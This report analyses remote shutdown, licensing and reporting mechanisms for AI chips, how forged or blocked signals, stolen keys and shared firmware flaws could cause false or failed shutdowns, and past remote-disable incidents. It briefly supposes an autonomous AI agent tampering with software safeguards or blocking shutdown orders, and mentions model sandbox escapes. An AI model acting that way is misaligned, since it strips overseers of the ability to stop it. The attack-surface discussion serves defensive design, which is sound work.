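# Cyber attacks on shutdown and reporting mechanisms in AI chips, and how to design against them

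## How a chip can be shut down or made to report from a distance

Most large AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Once a manufacturer has sold such a chip, it normally cannot control where the chip goes or what it computes. Researchers and some policymakers would like to change that by adding two kinds of feature. A remote shutdown feature would let an outside party, such as the manufacturer or a government agency, stop a chip or slow it down. A reporting feature would make the chip send evidence of its identity, its location, or how much it has computed.

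Both features can be attacked. An intruder who gained control of the shutdown feature could stop chips without authorization. An owner trying to escape the rules could block or forge the messages that the feature depends on. A chip's exposure to each attack depends on what has to reach it, and from whom, before it stops.

### Why governments and researchers want such features

The most immediate reason to build these mechanisms is smuggling. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the department can reliably find out who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper recounts a reported case in which a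 smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips first went into a data centre in Malaysia, where inspectors could see them, and the smuggler later sent them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can need years to expose one. If the chips had been built to report their location, they would have revealed that they had left Malaysia, either by reporting a new location or by failing to report.

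Manufacturers have so far relied mostly on checking customers by hand. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia in the summer of 2026 and sent out field inspectors (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*).

Researchers who worry about dangerous AI development want to use these mechanisms differently, to verify that developers comply with limits on risky training. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which can be copied freely, because chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies make. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips. They hope that governments that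 distrust each other could still agree to limit risky training if the hardware itself supplied proof of compliance.

More recently, the concern has extended to the software running on the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues consider an AI model that acts as an autonomous agent with broad access to its host computer. Such a model might tamper with any software safeguard, so they want the throttle built into the silicon, where the model can't alter it.

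Most of these ideas took their present form in two reports from January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip had valid, up-to-date internal software and, where the rules required one, a current licence. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a similar licensing scheme. Both reports started from security parts that commercial chips already contained. CNAS also argued that with better enforcement on the chip, the US could narrow its export controls and American firms would lose fewer sales.

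### Three ways to stop a chip

The simplest design is a shutdown order, a signed message that tells a working chip to stop or slow down. The issuer, the body with authority over the chip, signs the message using a private key, which is a long secret number. A mathematical procedure combines the key with the message to produce a signature, a short string of data. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create one. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. A chip that stores the issuer's public key can therefore tell a genuine order from a forgery without holding any of the issuer's secrets.

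If the owner cuts the chip off from the outside world, a shutdown order can't reach it and the chip keeps working. Ma and Forzani expect both human adversaries and the AI model itself to try to intercept or block such an order.

An operating licence is a signed, limited permission that a chip needs in order to keep working. The issuer shuts the chip down by not sending the next licence, which makes the scheme a dead man's switch. Most of the literature calls it offline licensing. The limit can be a date or an amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences good for a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. An owner can't avoid the shutdown by cutting the chip's connection, because the chip stops if no new licence arrives. This also means that owners who have done nothing wrong lose the use of their chips if a licence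 fails to reach them.

A tamper response needs no message. Sensors in or around the chip detect physical interference, and the chip then erases its keys or disables itself. The best-known example is in FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a family of designs that put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to oversee the AI chip. When the enclosure's circuits detect an intrusion, they wipe the stored secrets and can irreversibly blow microscopic fuses. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) makes it a basic requirement that even highly sophisticated tampering should not bypass the check and leave a usable device. Orders and licences both depend on this protection, because an owner who could open the package and cut out the checking circuit could ignore whatever the issuer signed.

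A chip can also be slowed down instead of switched off. In RAND's scheme, a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance. Ma and Forzani propose a more gradual slowdown. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU running typical language-model calculations and tested which restrictions on its memory system reduced performance most. Reducing a shared on-chip memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80% while the model was processing a prompt, but hardly affected text generation. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly cut performance by 80% during generation, but hardly affected prompt processing. Slowing a model in both stages therefore requires more than one control. The added circuitry is tiny, under about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage elements), and performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, a small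 fraction of a second. These results all come from a simulator, and they don't address how to decide when to slow a chip or how to prove that the command is genuine.

### What a chip can report

A report is of little use unless the recipient can tell that a particular chip produced it, so manufacturers build a private key, unique to each chip, into the silicon. The small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) is called the root of trust. Every time the chip starts, a procedure called secure boot verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and blocks any firmware that fails the check.

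With those parts in place, the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data centre GPU, has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and remote attestation. Nvidia built these features so that cloud customers sharing a machine could trust it with their data. They do not protect the GPU from a physical attack by someone who has it in their possession (Ansari, 2026, citing RAND), which is a threat an export-control regime has to address.

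Checking a chip's location also requires a clock. A landmark server, which is at a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is closer than this limit, and measurements from several servers narrow the region where it could be. The resulting location is coarse but may be enough to show that a chip is not in China, the example CNAS gives.

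To report how much computation it has done, a chip uses meters to record clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data transfers, then signs the totals. Regulators could use these totals to apply the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At present they depend on developers' own numbers. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but its designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner. The same meters would also track how much of an operating licence has been used, so an owner who falsified them could under-report computation and also keep running the chip past the licence's limit.

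The issuer can also use a chip's reports to decide whether to shut it down. CNAS suggests using operating licences to sanction owners who refuse a legally required verification, and some proposals for "region locking" would disable a chip that cannot prove its location. Under such a rule, an attacker can stop a chip by disrupting the location check, without tampering with the shutdown mechanism.

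### One licence renewal, step by step

Published designs differ in detail. O'Gara and colleagues set out a licence format based on earlier work by James Petrie, while *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which would scatter thousands of small licence-checking blocks across a chip, relies on nonces. A nonce is a number used once, which ties a reply to one request. A renewal that combines the two goes like this:

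1. Before the sale, the manufacturer writes a unique device ID and the issuer's public key into memory that nobody can alter afterwards. When the data centre operator switches the chip on, secure boot checks the firmware, so the code that will later judge the licence is the genuine code.
2. A meter counts down the current allowance. When it runs low, the chip draws a nonce from random electrical noise and outputs it together with the device ID. This is the request. The operator can forward it over the internet or, from an isolated data centre, carry it out by hand.
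3. The issuer looks up the device and decides whether to renew. Nothing in the cryptography settles the grounds for that decision, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as primarily a question of policy. The issuer might ask for a recent location report, or for evidence that the registered buyer still has the chip. If satisfied, it writes a licence containing the device ID, the nonce and a new allowance, and signs it with its private key.
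4. The chip checks the licence. A bad signature means a forgery. A wrong device ID means that someone has copied a licence meant for another chip. A wrong nonce points to a replay, the reuse of an old, genuine message to get its effect again. If any check fails, the chip discards the licence and the old allowance goes on running down.
5. If every check passes, the chip tops up its meter, deletes the nonce and carries on working. If the allowance reaches zero before a valid licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

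Petrie's earlier format, as O'Gara and colleagues present it, prevents replay without a nonce. Each licence carries a number one higher than the last, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. (It would have to reject an equal number too, or the latest licence would work twice.) With numbered licences the chip never needs to send anything out, but it must keep the last number through every loss of power, in memory that the owner cannot roll back to an earlier value. A chip that uses nonces needs no such record, because a fresh random number makes all old licences useless, but it does have to send data out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, which is a trivial load on the network but may still alarm the security staff of a data centre that allows no data out.

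### What exists in December 2026

Nvidia said in an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. Nothing public contradicts this. Sharma, in the November 2026 newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling commercial chips over an export violation. The lack of such cases is weak evidence about hidden features, but it is the only evidence available.

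A chip that has no kill switch today might still gain one through an update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding a basic form of licensing through new firmware, and estimates that existing AI chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. A manufacturer that controls which firmware a chip accepts already has much of what it needs to make such a change.

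Remote reporting is further along than remote shutdown. Nvidia's reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, is in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia decided to require it of cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data centre GPUs, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

Intel's On Demand service was the closest commercial equivalent of an operating licence. It let customers unlock extra functions on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, such as circuits that speed up encryption or data transfer. Customers could buy a one-time licence that activated a feature, either at the factory or after purchase, or use a metered service and pay for what they used. RAND pointed to On Demand as a precedent for licensing AI chips. The service shows that a processor in a customer's hands can keep working circuits locked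 until a licence arrives. It is much weaker evidence that such a lock would hold against a determined owner, because Intel locked only optional features, which customers who disliked the terms could do without.

Intel appears to have discontinued the service. It archived the public code that supported it in November 2025 and took most of the documents off its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Customers had complained about paying again for circuits already inside processors they had bought. The service's commercial failure is little evidence of how secure its locks were.

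Some newer products called "kill switches" stop AI agents rather than chips. In September 2026 Nvidia announced Sentry, a watchdog that monitors AI agents from a separate processor, the BlueField-4. Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross the limits of its software environment, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the popular label but adds that Sentry is not a universal off switch. Sentry follows policies set by the organisation that runs it and gives no outside authority a way to disable the GPU. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials, gives no outside authority that power either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* covers the Salesforce product alongside the CNAS proposal.

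Ansari's April 2026 review gives the most systematic account of how ready each feature is, using a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" features have functional prototypes or production systems; "near-term" features still need engineering work but no fundamental research; "requires R&D" features are technically plausible but have no working prototype; and "speculative" features are concepts with no clear path to implementation. Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than hardware tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

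| Feature | Ansari's rating | Closest thing built so far |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch embedded in the hardware | Requires R&D | Ma and Forzani's throttling circuits, in simulation |
| Remote disablement through licences | Requires R&D; speculative politically | Intel On Demand, for optional features only |
| Attestation | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D against highly capable attackers | Attestation on the H100 |
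| Location checks by timing | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Software location checks |
| Metering of computation | Requires R&D | Performance counters on the H100 |

The table seems to conflict with the estimate that firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year because the two assume different opponents. A firmware check can restrain an owner who does not attack the hardware, and CNAS recommended early versions on that basis, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. Ansari's rating of hardware-enforced licensing assumes owners who may glitch the chip's voltage, probe its circuits or, if they are states, compromise the supply chain.

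CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of serious technical effort. More than 18 months have passed since then, but the estimate counted from when firms began the work in earnest, and no chipmaker has publicly announced such a programme for remote shutdown. Ansari adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment, because new chips take that long to replace those already in data centres.

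## Setting the security requirement: false shutdowns, failed shutdowns and who would cause them

A chip with a remote shutdown feature can go wrong in two ways. In a false shutdown, the chip stops without a legitimate decision to stop it. In a failed shutdown, it keeps working when it should have stopped. A designer has to decide how much of each error is tolerable and which attackers the design must withstand. Reducing one error often increases the other, because many measures that make a chip harder to run without permission also make it easier to stop by mistake.

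### Forging a signal or blocking it

An attacker who can't break into the chip can still forge or block the messages it relies on. The effect depends on the kind of message.

| Signal | If an attacker forges it | If an attacker blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | False shutdown | Failed shutdown |
| Operating licence | Failed shutdown | False shutdown |
| Location report, under a rule that chips must stop if they can't prove where they are | Failed shutdown | False shutdown |

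Blocking an order or a licence is usually much easier than forging one. An attacker only has to interrupt a connection to block it, whereas forging it requires the issuer's private key or a flaw in the code that checks signatures.

With shutdown orders, the easy attack causes a failed shutdown, and the chip's owner is best placed to carry it out. James Petrie chose licences for this reason in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. With licences, the easy attack causes a false shutdown instead, which an outsider might want, so licences protect better than orders against smugglers but worse against saboteurs.

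The same reversal applies to the issuer's private key. If the design uses shutdown orders, a thief who steals the key can stop every chip that trusts it. If the design uses licences, the thief can keep all those chips running indefinitely. If every copy of the key is destroyed, nobody can order chips to shut down in the first design. In the second, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that the chips would be permanently disabled once their last allowance ran out. A licence issuer therefore has to keep its key secret to prevent failed shutdowns and avoid losing it to prevent false ones. Backup copies reduce the risk of loss but give thieves more places to look.

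Some designers may want a chip that needs licences and also obeys shutdown orders. Using both mechanisms makes failed shutdowns less likely than using only one, because an attacker who wanted to keep the chip running would have to block the orders and forge the licences. It also makes false shutdowns more likely, because an attacker could stop the chip by either forging an order or blocking the licences.

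### How redundancy trades one error for the other

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have dealt with this trade-off for decades. These systems close valves or cut power when, for instance, the pressure in a vessel rises too high. Engineers call a false shutdown a spurious trip. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. But Ye (2020) observes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers often ignore this and concentrate on whether the system will work in an emergency.

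Spurious trips reduce production, and each restart is a chance for someone to make a mistake. Ye also warns that operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Similarly, a data centre operator who had no wish to break the rules might look for a way around a mechanism in AI chips that kept stopping lawful work, so a high rate of false shutdowns would eventually cause failed shutdowns too.

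The standard way to reduce errors is to use several channels and let them vote. A channel is anything that can independently determine whether the chip should stop, such as a circuit that checks whether the licence has expired. Quorum signing applies the same idea to the issuer by requiring a set number of independent key holders to sign together.

Suppose that each channel misses a real demand to stop with probability *p* and trips falsely over some period with probability *q*, and that the channels fail independently. Under one-of-two voting, either channel can stop the chip. The system misses a real demand only if both channels miss it, which has probability *p*², but it trips falsely if either channel does. Two-of-two voting requires both channels to agree before the chip stops, so the system trips falsely only if both channels do, which has probability *q*², but it misses a real demand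 if either channel misses it. Two-of-three voting fails in either direction only if at least two channels make the same error. Exactly two channels can miss a demand in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three miss it with probability *p*³, so the system misses a demand with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Voting rule | Missed demand | False trip | Missed demand if *p* = 0.01 | False trip if *q* = 0.01 |
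|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | *p* | *q* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-of-two | *p*² | 2*q* − *q*² | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two-of-two | 2*p* − *p*² | *q*² | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two-of-three | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Compared with a single channel, one-of-two voting makes missed demands a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles false trips, and two-of-two voting does the reverse. Two-of-three voting makes both errors more than 30 times rarer but requires a third channel.

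Real plants do slightly worse because channels can break silently and stay broken until the next test. The refining industry magazine PTQ (2024) allows for this in its formulas. For the same voting rules, also starting from 0.01 per channel, it calculates a 0.0004 probability of missing a demand under two-of-three voting. Every channel is more likely to have broken towards the end of a test interval, so two channels are broken at once more often than a simple average would suggest.

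Ye's general rule is that if a system stops when any *M* of its *N* channels call for it, at least *N* − *M* + 1 channels must not trip falsely for it to keep running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip with thousands of licence-checking blocks. Each controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, so a single block that shuts off by mistake can spoil the whole computation. This is one-of-*N* voting, the extreme case, and an attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks to keep the chip running. With 10,000 independent blocks, keeping the chance of a false shutdown below 1% per chip per year would require each block's chance of tripping falsely to be no more than about one in a million per year.

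### Why the arithmetic fails against an attacker

Multiplying *p* by *p* is only correct if one channel's failure makes another's no more likely. Even without attackers this is rarely true, because channels share designs, software, power supplies and maintenance staff. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the usual correction. Engineers estimate β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting all the channels together, and calculate that fraction as though the system had no redundancy. Under two-of-three voting, the chance of a false trip becomes roughly

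β*q* + 3[(1 − β)*q*]².

A checklist in another safety standard, IEC 61508, gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.0012, four times the figure for independent channels. Most of that comes from the shared cause, which adding more channels of the same kind would not remove. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* (Littlewood, 1996) recounts a similar calculation for three redundant components. If they failed independently, each could have a failure probability of 0.018 and the system would still meet its target. With shared causes included, each component's failure probability had to be below 0.005.

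Engineers worked out these corrections for accidents, but an attacker deliberately searches for a shared cause. Langner (2017) told industrial safety engineers that a cyber attacker would logically manipulate several components together, even though traditional safety analysis leaves out such combinations as too improbable. Attackers have already targeted industrial shutdown systems, as in the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant. If one method works on every channel, β is effectively 1 and voting gives no protection. The attacker also changes *q*, which was 0.01 when false trips were accidents but is close to 1 once the attacker has a working method and decides to use it.

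Redundancy can still help if the channels have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for the chance that two checks, A and B, both miss the next attack:

P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

θ<sub>A</sub> is the chance that check A misses one particular attack, and *Q*<sub>A</sub> is its average over all the attacks that might come. The covariance term measures how far the two checks tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose that each check misses 1% of attacks. If their blind spots are unrelated, the covariance is zero and both checks miss 0.01% of attacks. If they have exactly the same blind spot, the covariance is 0.0099, both miss 1%, and the second check was a waste of money. If neither ever misses an attack that the other misses, the covariance is slightly negative and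 no attack gets past both. A designer who is choosing a second check should ask what the first one would miss, which may lead to a different choice from simply taking the next best check available.

Separate keys are one way to make channels differ. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, modelled a motor controller with two-of-three voting and encrypted messages on each channel. An attacker had to discover the keys of two channels to take control. Giving each channel its own key could substantially increase the attacker's work, but it would not protect against a serious flaw in the encryption itself, such as one planted by a corrupt supplier. They also warn that each extra channel can give attackers another way in, because an attacker can steal secret data by breaking any one channel that carries it.

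*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* applies this idea by mixing several block designs on one chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. An attacker who wants to keep the chip running must then find a flaw in every design. But any block can stop the chip, so an attacker who wants to shut it down needs a flaw in only one of the designs.

### Who would attack, and what they would want

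The attacker who gets most attention is the possessor, someone who holds the chip and wants it to keep running. This could be a smuggler, a company that has used up its allowance, or a government that has secretly broken a treaty. CNAS calls anyone trying to defeat the mechanism an "adversary", including an otherwise ordinary company evading a regulation. A possessor has physical access and plenty of time, and can ruin some chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

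An outsider wants to stop somebody else's chips. A rival state might do this during a crisis, and a criminal might threaten to do it for money. Outsiders normally can't touch their targets, although they may be able to buy a chip of the same model to study. They therefore have to work through something that reaches many chips remotely, such as the network or the issuer. Unlike a possessor, who gains little from unlocking a chip for one day, they need to succeed only briefly, because stopping a large data centre for a day may do all the damage they intend.

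Insiders already have some of the access that other attackers would need. An employee of the issuer could sell licences to a smuggler, causing failed shutdowns, or sign an order against a company they disliked, causing a false one. The issuer as a whole can also abuse its power through validly signed orders. According to Ansari, established AI companies might capture the regulator, governments might suppress academic or open-source research, and the few states that dominate chip production would gain leverage over those that import chips. No check on the chip can detect that a correctly signed order is illegitimate, so the only protection is rules about who must agree before anyone signs.

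Three published schemes sort attackers in other ways. Ansari's has three tiers, based mainly on resources. Tier 1 consists of commercial companies that want to avoid costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them. Tier 2 consists of well-funded groups outside government, which can buy equipment to disturb a chip's voltage or infer its secrets from its power use. Tier 3 consists of states with specialised laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits. Ansari considers laboratory work on thousands of individual chips implausible even for a state, and so sees a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger from tier 3.

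Petrie considers two attackers. The main one is a secret project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, trying to unlock chips in large numbers without anyone noticing. The more ambitious case is a state that unlocks chips openly. It may have helped design or make them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

CNAS distinguishes contexts by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt its definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

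These schemes overlap but don't match exactly. The secret project in Petrie's scheme falls under Ansari's tier 2 and CNAS's covert context, and his openly hostile state falls under tier 3 and the open context. A state that secretly violates a treaty it has signed has tier 3 resources but falls under the covert context. For such a state, Ansari recommends aiming for tamper evidence, so that an attack on the chips leaves traces for inspectors to find, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material. This only works while the state has something to lose from exposure. If it has left the treaty and is unlocking chips in public, the traces would tell inspectors nothing new.

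All three schemes concentrate on people who want to escape control. Petrie does aim to stop anyone from using the security blocks to prevent lawful use, and he lists attacks that would have that effect, such as destroying the issuer's keys. But both of his attackers want chips to run, so neither has a reason to try them. A designer who treated these lists as complete would know a lot about the possessor but very little about the saboteur. Tamper evidence is also much less useful against saboteurs, because finding traces of the attack afterwards doesn't restart the chips.

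### Where an attacker can get in

The mechanism extends well beyond the chip. The next table lists its main parts, what an attacker could do to each, and how many chips one successful attack could affect.

| Part | Attack | Error it can cause | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Bypass the check, extract the chip's key or falsify its meter; or set off the tamper sensors | Failed shutdown; false shutdown if the sensors react | Usually one chip |
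| Firmware | Exploit a flaw in the code that checks orders or licences | Either | Every chip with the same version |
| Host software | Discard incoming messages | Failed shutdown with orders, false shutdown with licences | The machines under the attacker's control |
| Network | Cut or slow the connection | Failed shutdown with orders, false shutdown with licences | One site, or several that share a provider |
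| Landmark servers | Overload them or corrupt their clocks | False shutdown if a chip can't prove its location; failed shutdown if a distant chip seems close | Every chip they check |
| Issuer | Steal or destroy the signing key | With orders, theft causes false and destruction causes failed shutdowns; with licences, the reverse | Every chip that trusts the key |
| Update pipeline | Distribute malicious firmware with a valid signature | Either | Every chip that accepts the update |
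| Supply chain | Plant a back door during design or manufacture | Either | A whole production run |
| Staff | Bribe, threaten or deceive someone with access | Either | Whatever that person's access covers |

Some defences against possessors give outsiders new ways to attack. O'Gara and colleagues consider owners who delay a chip's replies to make its location uncertain. They suggest that regulators could treat a chip as being in a restricted country unless the measurements rule that out. This is sensible if it leads to an inspection, but if it makes the chip stop, anyone who can slow the chip's traffic can shut it down.

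Forced updates create a similar risk. CNAS's security module would prevent a possessor from keeping old, vulnerable firmware. But anyone who took over the update pipeline could then send firmware that no owner could refuse.

The supply chain is hard to defend because a chip may already be compromised when the buyer receives it. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examined possible attacks from design through to manufacture and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, so it recommends layering several.

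### One flaw in every chip

The last column of the table matters more than it might seem. Rohlf (2024), responding to the proposals from CNAS and RAND, argued that a mechanism is only worth having if the cost of defeating it rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. The reasoning can be put as a simple equation. An attack on *n* chips costs

*C*(*n*) = *F* + *vn*,

where *F* is the one-off cost of working out the attack and *v* is the cost of repeating it on each chip.

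If every chip contains the same memory-safety flaw, a common kind of programming error that can let an attacker run their own code, then *v* is close to zero. If the attacker must use custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip, *v* is large. Suppose, using invented figures, that *F* is $1 million in both cases and the attacker wants to unlock 10,000 chips, the number in Petrie's security goal. The whole attack costs $1.1 million if *v* is $10, and $201 million if *v* is $20,000. The higher cost would deter most smugglers, but Petrie's billion-dollar project could still afford it.

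Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about servers. Guessing a separate password for each of *N* servers takes an attacker *N* times as much work as guessing one, but an attacker who finds a back door common to all the servers can break into every one with hardly any extra work.

Rohlf expects states to find any flaws the chips share. They can extract the firmware from a chip and analyse it, and may try to steal the source code or compromise the computers of the engineers who wrote it. CNAS cites the security processor in Apple's iPhone as a design that has held up well. Rohlf accepts this but thinks an adversary would invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone has spent on unlocking phones. Repairing a flaw would also be difficult, because the adversary would have the chips. CNAS's forced updates would partly address this problem if the flaw were outside the code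 that forces the updates and the manufacturer learned of it before the adversary used it.

Rohlf was writing about possessors, but his argument applies even more strongly to outsiders. A possessor with a slow, expensive method can still unlock chips one at a time. An outsider has no physical access to the chips, so almost any large-scale false shutdown has to come through something the chips share.

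A security requirement should limit how many chips any single compromise can reach, as well as each error rate, because average rates alone are misleading. If each of 10,000 chips has an independent 0.0003 chance of a false shutdown in a year, the operator will lose about three chips a year and can replace them from stock. If there is instead a 0.0003 chance each year that all 10,000 stop together, the average is still three a year, but the operator faces a small risk of losing everything. Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips, which is one way to limit the reach of a compromise.

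### Whether AI has made shared flaws cheaper to find

In 2026, AI models sharply reduced the cost of finding flaws in ordinary software. According to the newsletter article *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), the security startup depthfirst ran an AI agent over the code of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in June and reported 21 previously unknown flaws, some dating from 2003. The computing cost about $1,000. Anthropic's Mythos model had earlier found one 16-year-old flaw in the same code for roughly ten times as much.

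The number of flaws found has grown as well. Pplware's *Anthropic liberta o Claude Mythos após descobrir mais de 129 mil falhas* reports that security partners given restricted access to Mythos found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them serious or critical. The models are still improving, and Anthropic's November release was better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

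Raw counts of flaws exaggerate the danger somewhat. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) covers a separate search of 281 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 91% of them, but the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Of eight flaws that the model called critical, only one kept that rating after review, partly because source code doesn't show how people deploy a program.

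An attacker must also turn a flaw into a working attack, and AI models' ability to do this has risen abruptly. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 72% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test removed several of Firefox's normal defences, so it doesn't measure the success rate against a complete browser. In another case, Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of the machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. Help Net Security reports that finding a new flaw worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars.

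None of these searches examined the firmware of an AI chip, which is normally secret, so an attacker would first have to extract it. But Rohlf already assumed that a state could do so. He also notes that the protected software on such chips is usually written in C, as FFmpeg is, and often has memory-safety flaws. It would be unwise to assume that chip firmware is free of them.

AI has reduced *F*, the cost of working out an attack. There is no comparable evidence that it has reduced *v*, the cost of attacking each chip, for physical attacks, which still need equipment and skilled people for every chip. A design that relies on a shared flaw being hard to find has lost much of its protection, while one that forces the attacker to work on each chip separately has kept most of it.

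Manufacturers can use the same models, with the advantage of starting with the source code. But they have less time to fix flaws than they used to. A chipmaker that finds a flaw in its own firmware should assume that someone else will soon find it too. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a pair of severe flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites. Researchers at another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaws within days using a Google model, although the code had been in use for more than a decade.

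## What happened when similar remote-disable systems were attacked or failed

No widely deployed AI chip has a remote off-switch, so the best evidence about how one might fail comes from other products that can be disabled remotely or that disable themselves when a check fails. Examples include cars, satellite modems and refinery safety controllers.

The known incidents are much better evidence about false shutdowns than about shutdowns that failed. Customers complain about false shutdowns and the press reports them, but someone who defeats a lock has good reason to keep quiet. The incidents therefore can't show which problem is more common.

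| Case | Part reached | Error | Devices affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car immobilisers, Texas, 2010 | A dealer's online account | False shutdown | More than 100 cars | Ended when the dealer reset its passwords |
| Viasat modems, Europe, 2022 | Management network | False shutdown | 40,000 to 45,000 | Weeks; thousands never came back |
| Intoxalock breath-test locks, US, 2026 | The company's servers | False shutdown | Unknown, probably thousands | Eight days |
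| Porsche alarms, Russia, 2025 | Satellite link, cause unknown | False shutdown | Hundreds of cars | No reliable figure |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Safety controllers | False shutdown, although the malware could have caused a failed one | One refinery, twice | More than a week |
| Clipper chip, US, 1994 | Check on a reporting field | Equivalent of a failed shutdown | None known outside research | Not applicable |
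| CrowdStrike update, worldwide, 2024 | Update pipeline, no attacker | False shutdown | About 8.5 million computers | About ten days for 99% |

### Genuine commands from the wrong person

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted cars with devices that let it disable the ignition or sound the horn over the internet if a buyer fell behind on payments. In February 2010, more than 100 customers found that their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop. Police arrested a former employee and alleged that he had used a former colleague's password (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). The dealership had closed his own account when it laid him off. He allegedly began by searching for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 equipped cars and worked through it alphabetically (Wired, quoted in Schneier, *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*).

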